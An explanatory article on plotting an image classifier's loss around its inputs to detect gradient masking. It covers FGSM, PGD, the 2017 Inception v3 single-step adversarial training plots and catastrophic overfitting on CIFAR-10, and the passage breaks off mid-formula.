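# Plotting a classifier's loss around its inputs to detect masked gradients

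## How to plot the loss around an input and what to look for

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its weights, until a quantity called the loss is small on a collection of labelled images. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and ln 2 (about 0.69) when it is one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

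An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The standard rules let the attacker change each pixel value by at most a fixed budget, ε. The largest change to any pixel value is the ℓ∞ norm of the alteration, so these attacks are called ℓ∞-bounded. For CIFAR-10, a data set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel.

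Most attacks rely on the input gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel became brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains the network, also computes this gradient cheaply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of full size:

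x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the budget could raise it more, and Goodfellow and his coauthors suspected that neural networks are close enough to linear for the step to work. Projected gradient descent (PGD) depends much less on that assumption. It takes many small steps of size α, computes a new gradient after each one, and uses a projection Π to bring back any pixel that has left the budget:

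xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

PGD often starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated FGSM as a one-step attempt to maximize the loss within that budget. They used PGD for adversarial training, which trains the network on images that an attack has just altered so that it learns to classify them correctly too.

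Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under an attack. This is only an upper bound on the share that is truly robust, because a better attack may fool the classifier on more inputs. To tighten the bound, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Croce and Hein chose a mixture because some classifiers make one of these attacks fail dramatically while another still works.

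Loss plots help distinguish two reasons an attack can fail, which robust accuracy does not separate. Either no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, or adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them. The second case is called gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a local gradient direction that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

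### The formula and its origin

With the weights held fixed, the loss is a function of the image alone. Call this function the input loss surface. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 dimensions, so nobody can look at it whole. What one can draw is a slice, the part of the surface over a line or a plane through one chosen image. For a plane, choose two directions d₁ and d₂, each a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and compute

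z(a, b) = L(x + a·d₁ + b·d₂, y)

for a grid of values of a and b. The image itself sits at the origin. Setting b to zero gives the one-dimensional version, a curve.

The method adapts plots that researchers first made in weight space, where the data stay fixed and the weights vary. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, evaluated the training loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones and found a simple, nearly convex curve. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) confirmed this result on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but found that in larger modern settings the loss stayed high until close to the end of the line. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, made high-resolution plots of the loss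 on planes through trained weights. They had to correct for the scale of the weights, because multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 can leave the network's behaviour unchanged while making its plot look much flatter or sharper. Input-space plots don't have this problem, because pixels have a fixed scale. They also take far less computation, since each point needs the loss on one image instead of a whole training set.

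In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) used the same projection formula to plot the loss in weight space and in input space. They compared two networks of the same ResNet design, both with about 90 percent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Under an attack with a budget of 8 brightness steps, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0.0 percent, while the adversarially trained network kept 44.71 percent. The two loss surfaces looked much alike in weight space, both wide and flat. In input space, the ordinary network's image sat in a small, steep valley and the robust network's image in a broad one. The comparison covers too few networks to establish a general law, but it shows why questions about adversarial examples call for plots over inputs.

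### Making the plot

Start with an image that the classifier gets right, preferably one on which the attack failed, since the plot is meant to help explain that failure. Turn off any randomness used only in training, such as dropout. If the defense itself uses randomness, either reuse one random draw at every grid point or average the loss over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Otherwise, random differences between draws can look like features of the loss surface.

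The first direction, d₁, is usually the sign of the input gradient at x. This puts the path of FGSM on the horizontal axis, with the FGSM image at a = ε. The axis also has a convenient unit, because moving by a changes every pixel by exactly a. Some papers use the raw gradient instead. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), for example, pairs it with an orthogonal direction. A raw gradient puts most of the change into a few pixels, so its axis is harder to compare with an ℓ∞ budget.

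There is less agreement about d₂. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used a Rademacher vector, whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, took the signs of Gaussian noise, which gives the same distribution. Such a vector is already nearly orthogonal to d₁. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between the two is typically about 0.02. The drawback is that random directions are mostly harmless. When Yu and colleagues plotted an ordinary network, they found wrong classes only far from the image along a random axis, but within a single brightness step along the axes that attacks use.

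The plot is much more informative if the second axis is a direction already known to be adversarial. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) used the signed gradient of a different network whose adversarial examples also fooled the network under study. Zhang and colleagues pointed one axis at an adversarial example and chose the other at random, orthogonal to it. If the loss rises to a misclassification along the adversarial axis, within the budget, while the gradient axis reaches none, the plot contains a counterexample to the claim that the image is safe. A plot with a random second axis cannot be relied on to include such a counterexample. However, one has to find the adversarial direction first, by transfer or by a stronger attack.

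The range should cover at least −ε to ε on both axes, but how far this moves each pixel depends on how the directions are scaled. If d₁ and d₂ are both vectors of signs, some pixels change by a + b and others by a − b, so the largest change is |a| + |b|. The budget therefore covers a diamond, and the corners of a square plot lie at twice the budget. If the directions instead have unit Euclidean length, the range is too small. A unit vector in 3,072 dimensions has entries of about 1/55, so moving 8/255 along it changes a typical pixel by only about 0.14/255, and almost any surface looks smooth that close to the image. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by labelling its axes in whole FGSM steps.

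For each grid point, the plotting code builds the image, clips its pixel values to the valid range, runs the classifier, and records the loss. It should also record the predicted class, because the loss alone doesn't always show whether the classifier is right. With two classes, a loss above ln 2 means that the classifier is wrong. With ten classes, it may still be right at that loss, because the correct class can have the highest probability with only 0.3. An error is certain only when the loss is above ln 10, about 2.30.

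Computing d₁ takes a gradient, but evaluating the grid takes only forward passes. A 41 by 41 grid needs 1,681 of them, which a modern graphics processor can run quickly for one image. Randomized defenses need more passes because the loss at each point is averaged over many random draws. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defense built on random filters, used a 41 by 41 grid over ±3/255 in two random directions and averaged each point over the same 128 draws, which comes to 215,168 passes per image.

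Cross-entropy hardly changes once the classifier is confident, and Yu and colleagues complained that this leaves large blank regions in the plot. Their alternative is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, both taken before the softmax, the final operation that turns scores into probabilities. This margin keeps varying where the cross-entropy is flat, and it crosses zero exactly where the prediction changes.

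### A toy surface

A small invented example shows how an attack can follow a correct gradient and fail. Take an image of only two pixels, both somewhere in the middle of the brightness range, and a classifier with two classes. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, in brightness steps, with a budget of 8 for each. Suppose the loss is

L(a, b) = 0.2 + 0.5·a·exp(−|a|) + 0.04·b²

At the origin the loss is 0.2, so the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.82. The slope is 0.5 along a and exactly zero along b. The gradient points along a, so FGSM moves the input only in that direction, by the full amount allowed.

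| Change to one pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss along a (b = 0) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Loss along b (a = 0) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 2.76 |

The step of 8 along a passes over a small peak at a = 1 and ends at a loss of about 0.20, so the attack achieves nothing. A step of 8 along b, a direction the gradient did not point in, raises the loss to 2.76 and cuts the probability of the correct class to 0.06. The classifier starts to misclassify the input at b = 3.5, less than half the budget.

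PGD also fails on this surface if it starts exactly at the image. Its steps never leave the line b = 0, and with a step size of 1 it stops at the top of the peak, where the loss is 0.38 and the classification is still correct. A random start lets it escape. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the slope along b is tiny but not zero, and PGD takes a full step in that direction because it uses only the sign of the gradient. After eight steps of size 1, it reaches b = 8 and a loss of about 2.9. Few gradient entries are exactly zero in real networks, so this toy example exaggerates how completely PGD can get stuck, though it does not much exaggerate the failure of FGSM.

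Teymourian and colleagues found a surface of this kind in a network they trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at a budget of 8/255 until it lost its robustness to PGD. Their plots show a bump in the loss near the image that flattens out farther along the FGSM direction. Consistent with that shape, the network classified 38 percent of images correctly against FGSM steps of 3/255 and 91 percent against steps of 5/255, so the attack was weaker at the larger budget. Against PGD, it classified less than 0.2 percent correctly at both sizes.

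The toy example also shows that a coarse grid can hide a peak in the loss. With 41 points from −8 to 8, the spacing is 0.4 and the highest reading along a is 0.381, close to the true peak of 0.384. With a spacing of 4, the readings along a are 0.20, 0.16, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.20. The true peak is 0.18 above the loss at the origin, but the coarse grid shows a rise of only 0.04, which no reader would notice on a vertical axis that has to reach 2.8 to fit the losses along b. The coarse plot would still reveal that the image is vulnerable, but not why the attack missed the vulnerability. If the second axis had been a harmless direction, the coarse plot would have made the classifier look robust.

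Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe faced the same objection to their plots of the loss along lines in weight space. They placed 200 points on the whole line and another 200 on its first and last hundredth, and found no small structures. The equivalent for an input plot is a second, closer plot around the origin, which takes no more computation than the first.

### Three warning shapes

Where gradient attacks work as intended, the loss rises along the gradient axis up to the edge of the budget, without abrupt changes of slope. Vivek and Babu found that the average loss of a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 increased steadily with the size of the FGSM step, but the loss of an FGSM-trained network did not. The loss can depart from this steady rise in three main ways.

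A sharp ridge or peak right at the image is the shape seen in the toy example. The gradient is correct at the image but becomes wrong a very short distance away, so a single large step overshoots. Tramèr and colleagues published the best-known case, an Inception v3 network whose loss curves sharply around the image. Attacks that take small steps or start elsewhere often get past the ridge because it is so close to the image. The sign to look for in a plot is loss that rises and then falls along the gradient axis within the budget, especially if it keeps rising along the other axis.

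The second shape is a flat surface. If the classifier's probability for the correct class rounds to 1, the loss rounds to zero, and the gradient can be zero as well. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged and PGD stays at its starting point. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, found such zero gradients in two of its networks and traced them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

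Flatness is the hardest of these shapes to interpret, because many authors treat it as a sign of robustness, which is reasonable for a surface with a gentle, measurable slope but unsafe for one that is zero to within rounding error. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), for example, plots the loss along the gradient direction and a random one, and treats sharp peaks as a sign of vulnerability and a flat surface as a sign of robustness. The two kinds of flat surface can look identical at the usual size of a printed figure, but the numbers on the vertical axis and the size of the gradient at the image distinguish them. If the loss has rounded to zero, plotting the margin instead will often show the slopes that the cross-entropy flattened.

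On a noisy or bumpy surface, the loss rises and falls between neighbouring points, so the gradient at one point has little to do with the gradient at the next. PGD then moves erratically or settles on a minor peak. Some of this roughness can come from a random defense that treats the same image differently each time. Zhang and colleagues found an extremely "spiky" surface on such a defense, and it became much smoother once they held the random draw fixed. Roughness can also come from the network itself. Engstrom and colleagues saw a "bumpier" surface around some images for a network trained with a method called logit pairing. Their attack needed more steps on this network than on an ordinary one, but it still reduced accuracy to almost nothing. How much roughness should count as a warning is a matter of judgement. *Keep It Real* (2025), on defenses that compress images before classifying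 them, treats a spiky and irregular surface as a sign of "some level" of masking but gives no threshold.

These shapes overlap with an older classification by cause, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2018. As *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) summarizes it, gradients stop being useful to an attacker when they are shattered (missing or incorrect because of non-differentiable operations or numerical instability), are stochastic, or vanish or explode. A flat plain goes with vanishing gradients, and a noisy surface with stochastic or shattered ones. The sharp ridge fits none of these causes well. In the toy example, the gradient at the image exists, is exactly right, is the same every time and has an ordinary size. A test that inspects only that gradient would miss the fault, which becomes visible only when one evaluates the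 loss some distance away.

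## Single-step adversarial training on ImageNet: the Inception v3 plots of 2017

The Inception v3 network with the sharp ridge came from an attempt to scale up adversarial training. Earlier work had tested defenses only on small data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet. This data set has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They tried training with iterative attacks, but these took a lot of computation and they saw no benefit, so they used single-step attacks instead.

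Their step differs from FGSM in its target. FGSM raises the loss for the correct class. The single-step least-likely method, or Step-LL, instead lowers the loss for y_LL, the class to which the network gives the lowest probability:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y_LL))

They avoided FGSM because of a side effect they called label leaking. A network they had trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 87.0 percent of such examples at a budget of 16 brightness steps, but only 76.6 percent of unaltered images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and they believed that the network had learned to identify the label from the resulting pattern. The effect disappeared with Step-LL, which doesn't use the correct label.

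Half the images in each training batch of 32 were Step-LL examples, each with a random budget of up to 16. At a budget of 16, an ordinary Inception v3 classified 29.5 percent of Step-LL examples correctly, and the adversarially trained one classified 73.9 percent correctly. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 78.4 to 77.6 percent.

When Kurakin and his coauthors applied the least-likely step repeatedly, the network's accuracy at the same budget was 1.5 percent, and they did not claim that it was robust to every attack. They argued that the defense helped against black-box attackers, who cannot see the network's weights and have to build adversarial examples on their own network, hoping they transfer. Among four ordinary Inception networks, FGSM examples that fooled one network also fooled another 47 to 59 percent of the time, compared with only 9 to 15 percent for iterative least-likely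 examples. A black-box attacker would therefore do best with single steps, which the new network seemed to resist.

The defended network's accuracy against Step-LL looks suspicious in hindsight, because it rose from 73.5 percent at a budget of 2 to 74.5 percent at a budget of 8. A larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot get weaker as the budget grows. The ordinary network's accuracy also changed little, falling from 30.8 to 27.2 percent, so the pattern alone would not have singled out the defended network. It does show that a single step uses a large budget poorly.

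### Two ways to make the training loss small

Tramèr and colleagues, a group that included Kurakin and Goodfellow, traced the problem to the training objective. Adversarial training is meant to find weights that minimize the worst loss within the budget, averaged over images:

average over (x, y) of max L(x′, y), where ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Single-step training substitutes the loss at the one point that the attack reaches:

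average over (x, y) of L(x_FGSM, y)

A sufficiently flexible network can make this second quantity small in at least two very different ways. The intended one is real robustness, in which the loss is close to zero everywhere within the budget:

L(x_FGSM, y) ≈ max L(x′, y) ≈ 0

The alternative is a surface on which the attack ends up in a harmless place:

L(x_FGSM, y) ≪ max L(x′, y)

Tramèr and his coauthors call this alternative a degenerate minimum. It is possible because the attack computes its direction from the same weights that training adjusts. Training can lower the loss where the step lands, or it can change the gradient at the image so that the step lands somewhere else. Changing the gradient requires only a little curvature in the loss near the image, and the loss farther away can stay as high as before in directions the step never takes. The training loss is small in both cases,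 so it can't be used to tell them apart.

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, a single signed step would find the true maximum, so the degenerate minimum could not exist. The danger therefore depends on how nonlinear a network can make its loss. The equations establish only that the degenerate minimum is possible, and experiments are needed to determine whether training reaches it.

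The degenerate minimum also differs from label leaking. In label leaking, the network learns to read the label from the perturbation, but the altered images might still fool other networks. At the degenerate minimum, the perturbations themselves should be poor. Tramèr and his coauthors tested this by running each network's Step-LL examples through other networks. Inception v4, an undefended relative of Inception v3, misclassified 39.2 percent of the examples made on the ordinary Inception v3 but only 31.1 percent of those made on the adversarially trained one. The researchers concluded that adversarial training had weakened the attack as well as changing the network's response to it.

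This evidence is weaker than it looks, because strong attacks can also transfer badly. Kurakin and his coauthors had already found that iterative examples almost always fool the network they were made on but seldom fool another. Showing that the gradient misleads the attack requires examining the defended network's loss surface.

### The plot and its second axis

To check for masked gradients, Tramèr and his coauthors plotted the loss of the adversarially trained Inception v3 over a plane around an image. The first axis was the sign of that network's own gradient at the image, and the second was the sign of the gradient of another Inception network whose adversarial examples transfer to it. They published two plots of the surface, one over a wide range and one enlarged around the image. The surface is highly curved close to the image, and the slope there is a poor guide to where the loss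 is high on the wider plot.

The wide view shows where the loss is high but not why a gradient attack would fail to go there. The enlargement explains the failure by showing that the gradient describes a feature so small that it gives the attacker almost no information about the rest of the slice. Without the wide view, a reader would see strong curvature but have no evidence that it hides anything.

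The plot is convincing because its second axis is an adversarial direction taken from another model. With a random second axis, the loss would probably have stayed low in both directions, and the curvature at the centre would have looked like a harmless irregularity in a robust model's loss.

The transfer results show how much better the borrowed directions were, and they are a separate sign of masking. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had a top-1 error of 22.0 percent on unaltered images. With a budget of 16/256, Step-LL produced the following top-1 errors on that network.

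| Network that supplied the gradient | Error on the adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|
| The adversarially trained Inception v3 itself | 26.6% |
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 35.6% |
| Inception v4 | 36.3% |
| Ordinary Inception ResNet v2 | 35.2% |
| Adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 | 35.9% |

Against the adversarially trained Inception v3, all four gradients borrowed from other networks caused more errors than its own gradient, so a single-step attacker who knew the weights did worse than one who had never seen them. For the ordinary Inception v3, its own gradient caused more errors, as is normal, at 69.6 percent compared with 43.8 percent for the best borrowed gradient. These results also weaken the hope of indirect robustness, because the single-step examples that transfer well did more damage.

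A single plotted image may not be typical. In an appendix, Tramèr and colleagues showed the same curvature around more ImageNet images, with the second axis taken from Inception v4. They also found it in a small network they had trained on MNIST with FGSM, again using a gradient from a different architecture. These examples make it less likely that the first plot was a coincidence, but they are not enough to establish how common the ridge is across a data set.

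### Measurements behind the picture

Tramèr and his coauthors measured how well the single step worked on 1,000 random test images. The approximation ratio is the loss that Step-LL reaches divided by the highest loss possible within the budget. That maximum is unknown, so they substituted the loss reached by an iterative attack. The true maximum is at least that high, so the reported ratios are upper bounds on the true ones.

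The ratio was 19 percent for the ordinary Inception v3 and 7 percent for the adversarially trained one. For Inception ResNet v2, a larger network that they trained in the same way, it fell from 17 to 8 percent. The ratio is the share of the optimum that the step attains, although they write that Step-LL gets "within 19%" of the optimum, which would normally mean that it reaches at least 81 percent of it. On that reading, a fall to 7 percent would be an improvement in the attack, the opposite of their conclusion. Their MNIST results, which they label as approximation ratios, fall to 0 percent in two networks, and this also makes sense only if the ratio is the share attained.

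The ratio is only 19 percent for the ordinary network, even though the attack makes it misclassify 69.6 percent of images. An image counts as misclassified as soon as another class scores higher, and an iterative attack can keep raising the loss far beyond that point. The evidence of masking is therefore the drop in the ratio between two networks of the same design, since a low ratio alone is not a sign of it.

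The cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations also fell, from 0.13 on the ordinary network to 0.02 on the defended one. If the loss were close to linear, both attacks would move in nearly the same direction and the value would be close to 1, so even the ordinary network's loss is far from linear at this budget. An Inception v3 image has 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers, and a random vector of signs that long would typically have a cosine of only about 0.002 with any fixed direction. The single step on the defended network was therefore still aligned with the multi-step perturbation, but only slightly.

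The average gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) at the images rose from 0.10 in the ordinary network to 0.17 in the defended one. The loss surface had become steeper there, as one would expect if a ridge had formed. A nearly flat surface could also have misdirected the single step, but the increase in the norm means that flatness is not the general explanation.

On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the approximation ratio of FGSM in every architecture tested, but by very different amounts:

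| MNIST network | Ratio with ordinary training | Ratio with FGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| A (convolutional) | 17% | 0% |
| B (convolutional, with input dropout) | 25% | 8% |
| B without input dropout | 23% | 1% |
| C (convolutional) | 25% | 0% |
| D (fully connected) | 49% | 16% |

Network D had the most nearly linear loss and kept the highest ratio, which fits the argument that a network needs curvature to reach the degenerate minimum. Input dropout, which deletes random pixels during training, also helped. Tramèr and his coauthors presume that it varies the perturbations enough to make them harder to evade with one fixed distortion. But it helped only slightly in the other architectures. The researchers left it out on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it lowers accuracy too much there.

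They also counted adversarial directions around 500 correctly classified ImageNet images. For each image, they looked for up to 100 mutually orthogonal perturbations of full size, all aligned as closely as possible with the signed gradient. If k orthogonal sign vectors each have a cosine of at least c with the signed gradient, c cannot exceed 1/√k. For 100 vectors the limit is 0.1, and a vector at that limit matches the gradient's sign on about 55 percent of the pixel values. For the ordinary Inception v3, they found more than 50 adversarial directions around 30 percent of the images.

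At budgets of 10 and above, none of these gradient-aligned directions was adversarial for about 80 percent of the images on the adversarially trained network, while at least 90 were adversarial for most of the rest. A plot around an image from the smaller group could therefore show the gradient working perfectly well. Images in the larger group are not necessarily safe, because the search covered only directions partly aligned with the gradient, which may itself be misleading.

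### From the plot to an attack

If the distortion is confined to the immediate neighbourhood of the image, an attacker can leave that neighbourhood before computing a gradient. Tramèr and his coauthors turned this idea into an attack called R+FGSM. It spends part of the budget, α, on a random vector of signs and the remainder on a gradient step from the new point:

x′ = x + α · sign(N(0, I))

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y))

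N(0, I) is Gaussian noise drawn independently for each pixel value. The two steps together change no pixel value by more than ε, and the attack still needs only one gradient. In R+Step-LL, the version used on ImageNet, the second step moves toward the least likely class.

The toy surface from the previous section shows why this can work. With a budget of 8, FGSM followed the gradient along a and ended at a loss of 0.20. If R+FGSM uses half of the budget for its random step, that step ends at one of the four points where a and b are each 4 or −4. The small peak has almost vanished there, and the gradient has a clear component along b that points away from the image. A gradient step of 4 then brings b to 8 or −8. The final loss is about 2.76 from any of the four points.

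On ImageNet, Tramèr and his coauthors compared three attacks at a budget of 16/256, again with half of the budget going to the random step. The top-1 errors on 10,000 images were:

| Network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
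| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step raised the error by 38 percentage points on the adversarially trained Inception v3 and by 6 to 10 points on the ordinary networks. Tramèr and his coauthors took the smaller increases as a sign that loss surfaces are generally less smooth close to the data. Some increase in error from a random step is therefore normal, and only an unusually large one suggests masking.

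More surprisingly, R+Step-LL beat the attack with two gradient steps on the adversarially trained Inception v3, even though it computes only one gradient. Tramèr and his coauthors concluded that this network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), also describes the result as strengthening the suspicion of gradient masking, since random guesses should not beat actual gradients. But the random step can help without raising the loss itself, if it reaches a point where the next gradient is more useful than it would be after a gradient step. On the other defended network, Inception ResNet v2, the two gradient steps remained slightly stronger.

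The success of R+Step-LL nevertheless supports the reading of the plot better than more plots would have. The plot suggested that a short step in any direction would restore much of the gradient's usefulness, and this prediction held over 10,000 images. On MNIST, a random step also raised the error of every FGSM-trained network except the one with input dropout. In network B without dropout, the error rose from 4.3 to 40.6 percent.

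R+Step-LL is mainly useful to an attacker who can compute the target's gradients, because the random step makes examples transfer less well. R+Step-LL examples made on the adversarially trained Inception v3 fooled that network 64.8 percent of the time, but Inception v4 misclassified only 23.2 percent of them, compared with 31.1 percent for plain Step-LL. This is another reason not to judge a perturbation's strength by how well it transfers.

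### Attempts at repair

Since the degenerate minimum depends on the network's influence over the attack it trains on, Tramèr and his coauthors proposed removing part of that influence. In ensemble adversarial training, some of the adversarial examples come from other networks that are already trained and kept fixed. The network in training can't weaken those examples by changing its own loss surface. For each batch, the procedure randomly picks either the current network or one of the fixed ones as the source.

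They trained one Inception v3 with two fixed networks and another with three. The second-to-last column below shows the highest error caused by any of 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in the training.

| Inception v3 | Unaltered images | Own Step-LL | Worst transferred attack | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 19% |
| Adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 7% |
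| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 13% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 18% |

With three fixed networks, the ratio returned almost to its ordinary level. Two gradient steps also went back to being a stronger attack than R+Step-LL, which suggests that the local gradients were informative again. For Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training raised the ratio from 8 to 14 percent.

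Testing these networks only on their own Step-LL examples would rank them wrongly. The network with three fixed companions has an error of 43.3 percent on that test, compared with 26.6 percent for the plain adversarially trained one, although it resists transferred attacks better. Part of the increase occurs because its own Step-LL examples made up only a quarter of the adversarial examples in its training. A less distorted gradient also makes the attack stronger, so a defense can look worse on a single-step test because it masks its gradient less.

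Less masking did not make the networks robust to an attacker who knows the weights. Their errors under the iterative least-likely attack and R+Step-LL remained similar to those of the plain adversarially trained network. The ordinary Inception v3 has the highest ratio in the table but no useful robustness, because the ratio measures how much one can trust a single gradient step, not how much a better attack can raise the loss.

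Even the gains against transferred attacks did not hold up against later attacks. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 placed first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial defenses, with a score of 95.3 percent. Tramèr and his coauthors had derived a theoretical bound on its error under future attacks, but the bound applies only if those attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training, and the later attacks were much stronger. In an April 2020 note, the group reported that the strongest, by Wu and others, cut the network's accuracy to 22 percent at a budget of 16/255. By then other researchers had applied multi-step adversarial training to ImageNet, and the group described ensemble training as superseded.

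Tramèr and his coauthors tried the more obvious remedy of training on the new attack itself. On MNIST, they trained network A on R+FGSM examples for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. It then correctly classified more than 90 percent of R+FGSM examples, but only 18.0 percent of examples from PGD with 20 steps. The random start had helped the attack avoid one distortion of the loss surface, but training against that attack did not make the network robust.

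The failure turned out to depend on the training procedure. The note of April 2020 calls it surprising that Wong and others had obtained robustness comparable to that of multi-step training with a very similar randomized single-step method. They had tuned the sizes of the random and gradient steps and stopped training early. Early stopping matters because a network can suddenly lose its robustness during single-step training, which is now called catastrophic overfitting. The network's loss can be plotted both before and after this happens.

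## Fast adversarial training on CIFAR-10: the surface before and after catastrophic overfitting

PGD training is slow because a ten-step attack requires eleven rounds of backpropagation per batch, ten to build the adversarial examples and one to update the weights. Ordinary training takes one round and training on FGSM examples takes two, so researchers kept returning to single-step training even though it had not made the ImageNet networks robust.

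Wong, Rice and Kolter made it look practical in *Fast is better than free* (2020). This was the randomized single-step method whose results had surprised Tramèr's group. Its gradient step begins at a random point:

δ = Π(η + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + η, y)))

Each entry of η is a random number between −ε and ε, and Π is the same projection as in PGD. The recommended step α for CIFAR-10 is 1.25ε, which is 10/255 at a budget of 8/255. Unlike R+FGSM, this method takes a gradient step longer than the budget and then uses the projection to bring the perturbation back within it. This leaves about five in eight entries of the perturbation at −ε or ε.

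Wong and his coauthors also identified catastrophic overfitting, in which a network loses its robustness to PGD within a single epoch but still resists FGSM. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records a typical case in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1 to 0.0 percent, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5 to 86.7 percent. The random start raised the largest budget at which training avoided catastrophic overfitting from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero.

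The network ends up at the kind of degenerate minimum that Tramèr and his coauthors described. They plotted only networks that had finished training, but because catastrophic overfitting is sudden, one can plot the same network before and after it.

### Two plots from one training run

Vivek and Babu trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples. They plotted its loss around an image after 4,000 and 60,000 weight updates, with the signed gradient on one axis and random signs on the other. Only the later surface curves sharply, and it does so close to the image.

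Because the second axis is random, the evidence that adversarial examples exist comes from a separate set of plots, which show the average loss that FGSM and PGD reach at each budget. The two attacks reached similar losses at 8/255 after 4,000 updates, but after 60,000, PGD reached a much higher loss than FGSM, and the loss under FGSM no longer rose steadily with step size.

Vivek and Babu also tracked the distance between the network's outputs on FGSM examples and its outputs on examples made by other attacks, including R+FGSM. The distances began to grow after about 8,000 updates. The late plot shows the surface about 52,000 updates after this growth began, so it does not show how the ridge formed.

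For comparison, they trained the same architecture on PGD examples. Its surface had no sharp curvature at either point in training, the gap between FGSM and PGD stayed small, and so did the distances between outputs. The architecture and the data alone therefore do not account for the ridge. The finished networks had the following accuracies at a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Unaltered images | Own FGSM examples | PGD, 20 steps | FGSM examples from a VGG-11 |
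|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.75% | 28.16% | 0.00% | 48.46% |
| FGSM | 94.04% | 98.54% | 0.01% | 78.70% |
| PGD | 86.30% | 53.96% | 47.92% | 82.67% |

The FGSM-trained network classified its own FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images, but it was far less accurate on examples generated from an ordinary VGG-11 than on its own. The PGD-trained network was more accurate on the VGG-11 examples than on its own.

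The FGSM-trained network was also no more robust than the ordinary, undefended one when measured by the distance to the nearest error. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that causes a misclassification. The average change it needed was 0.12 for the ordinary network, 0.10 for the FGSM-trained one and 0.88 for the PGD-trained one.

Two plots cannot show whether the curvature causes the failure or merely accompanies it. Vivek and Babu went some way towards an answer by turning the differences between the two networks into penalties during training. One penalty applies when the loss after a small FGSM step is too high relative to the loss after a large one:

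loss(large) + λ · max(0, loss(small) − τ · loss(large))

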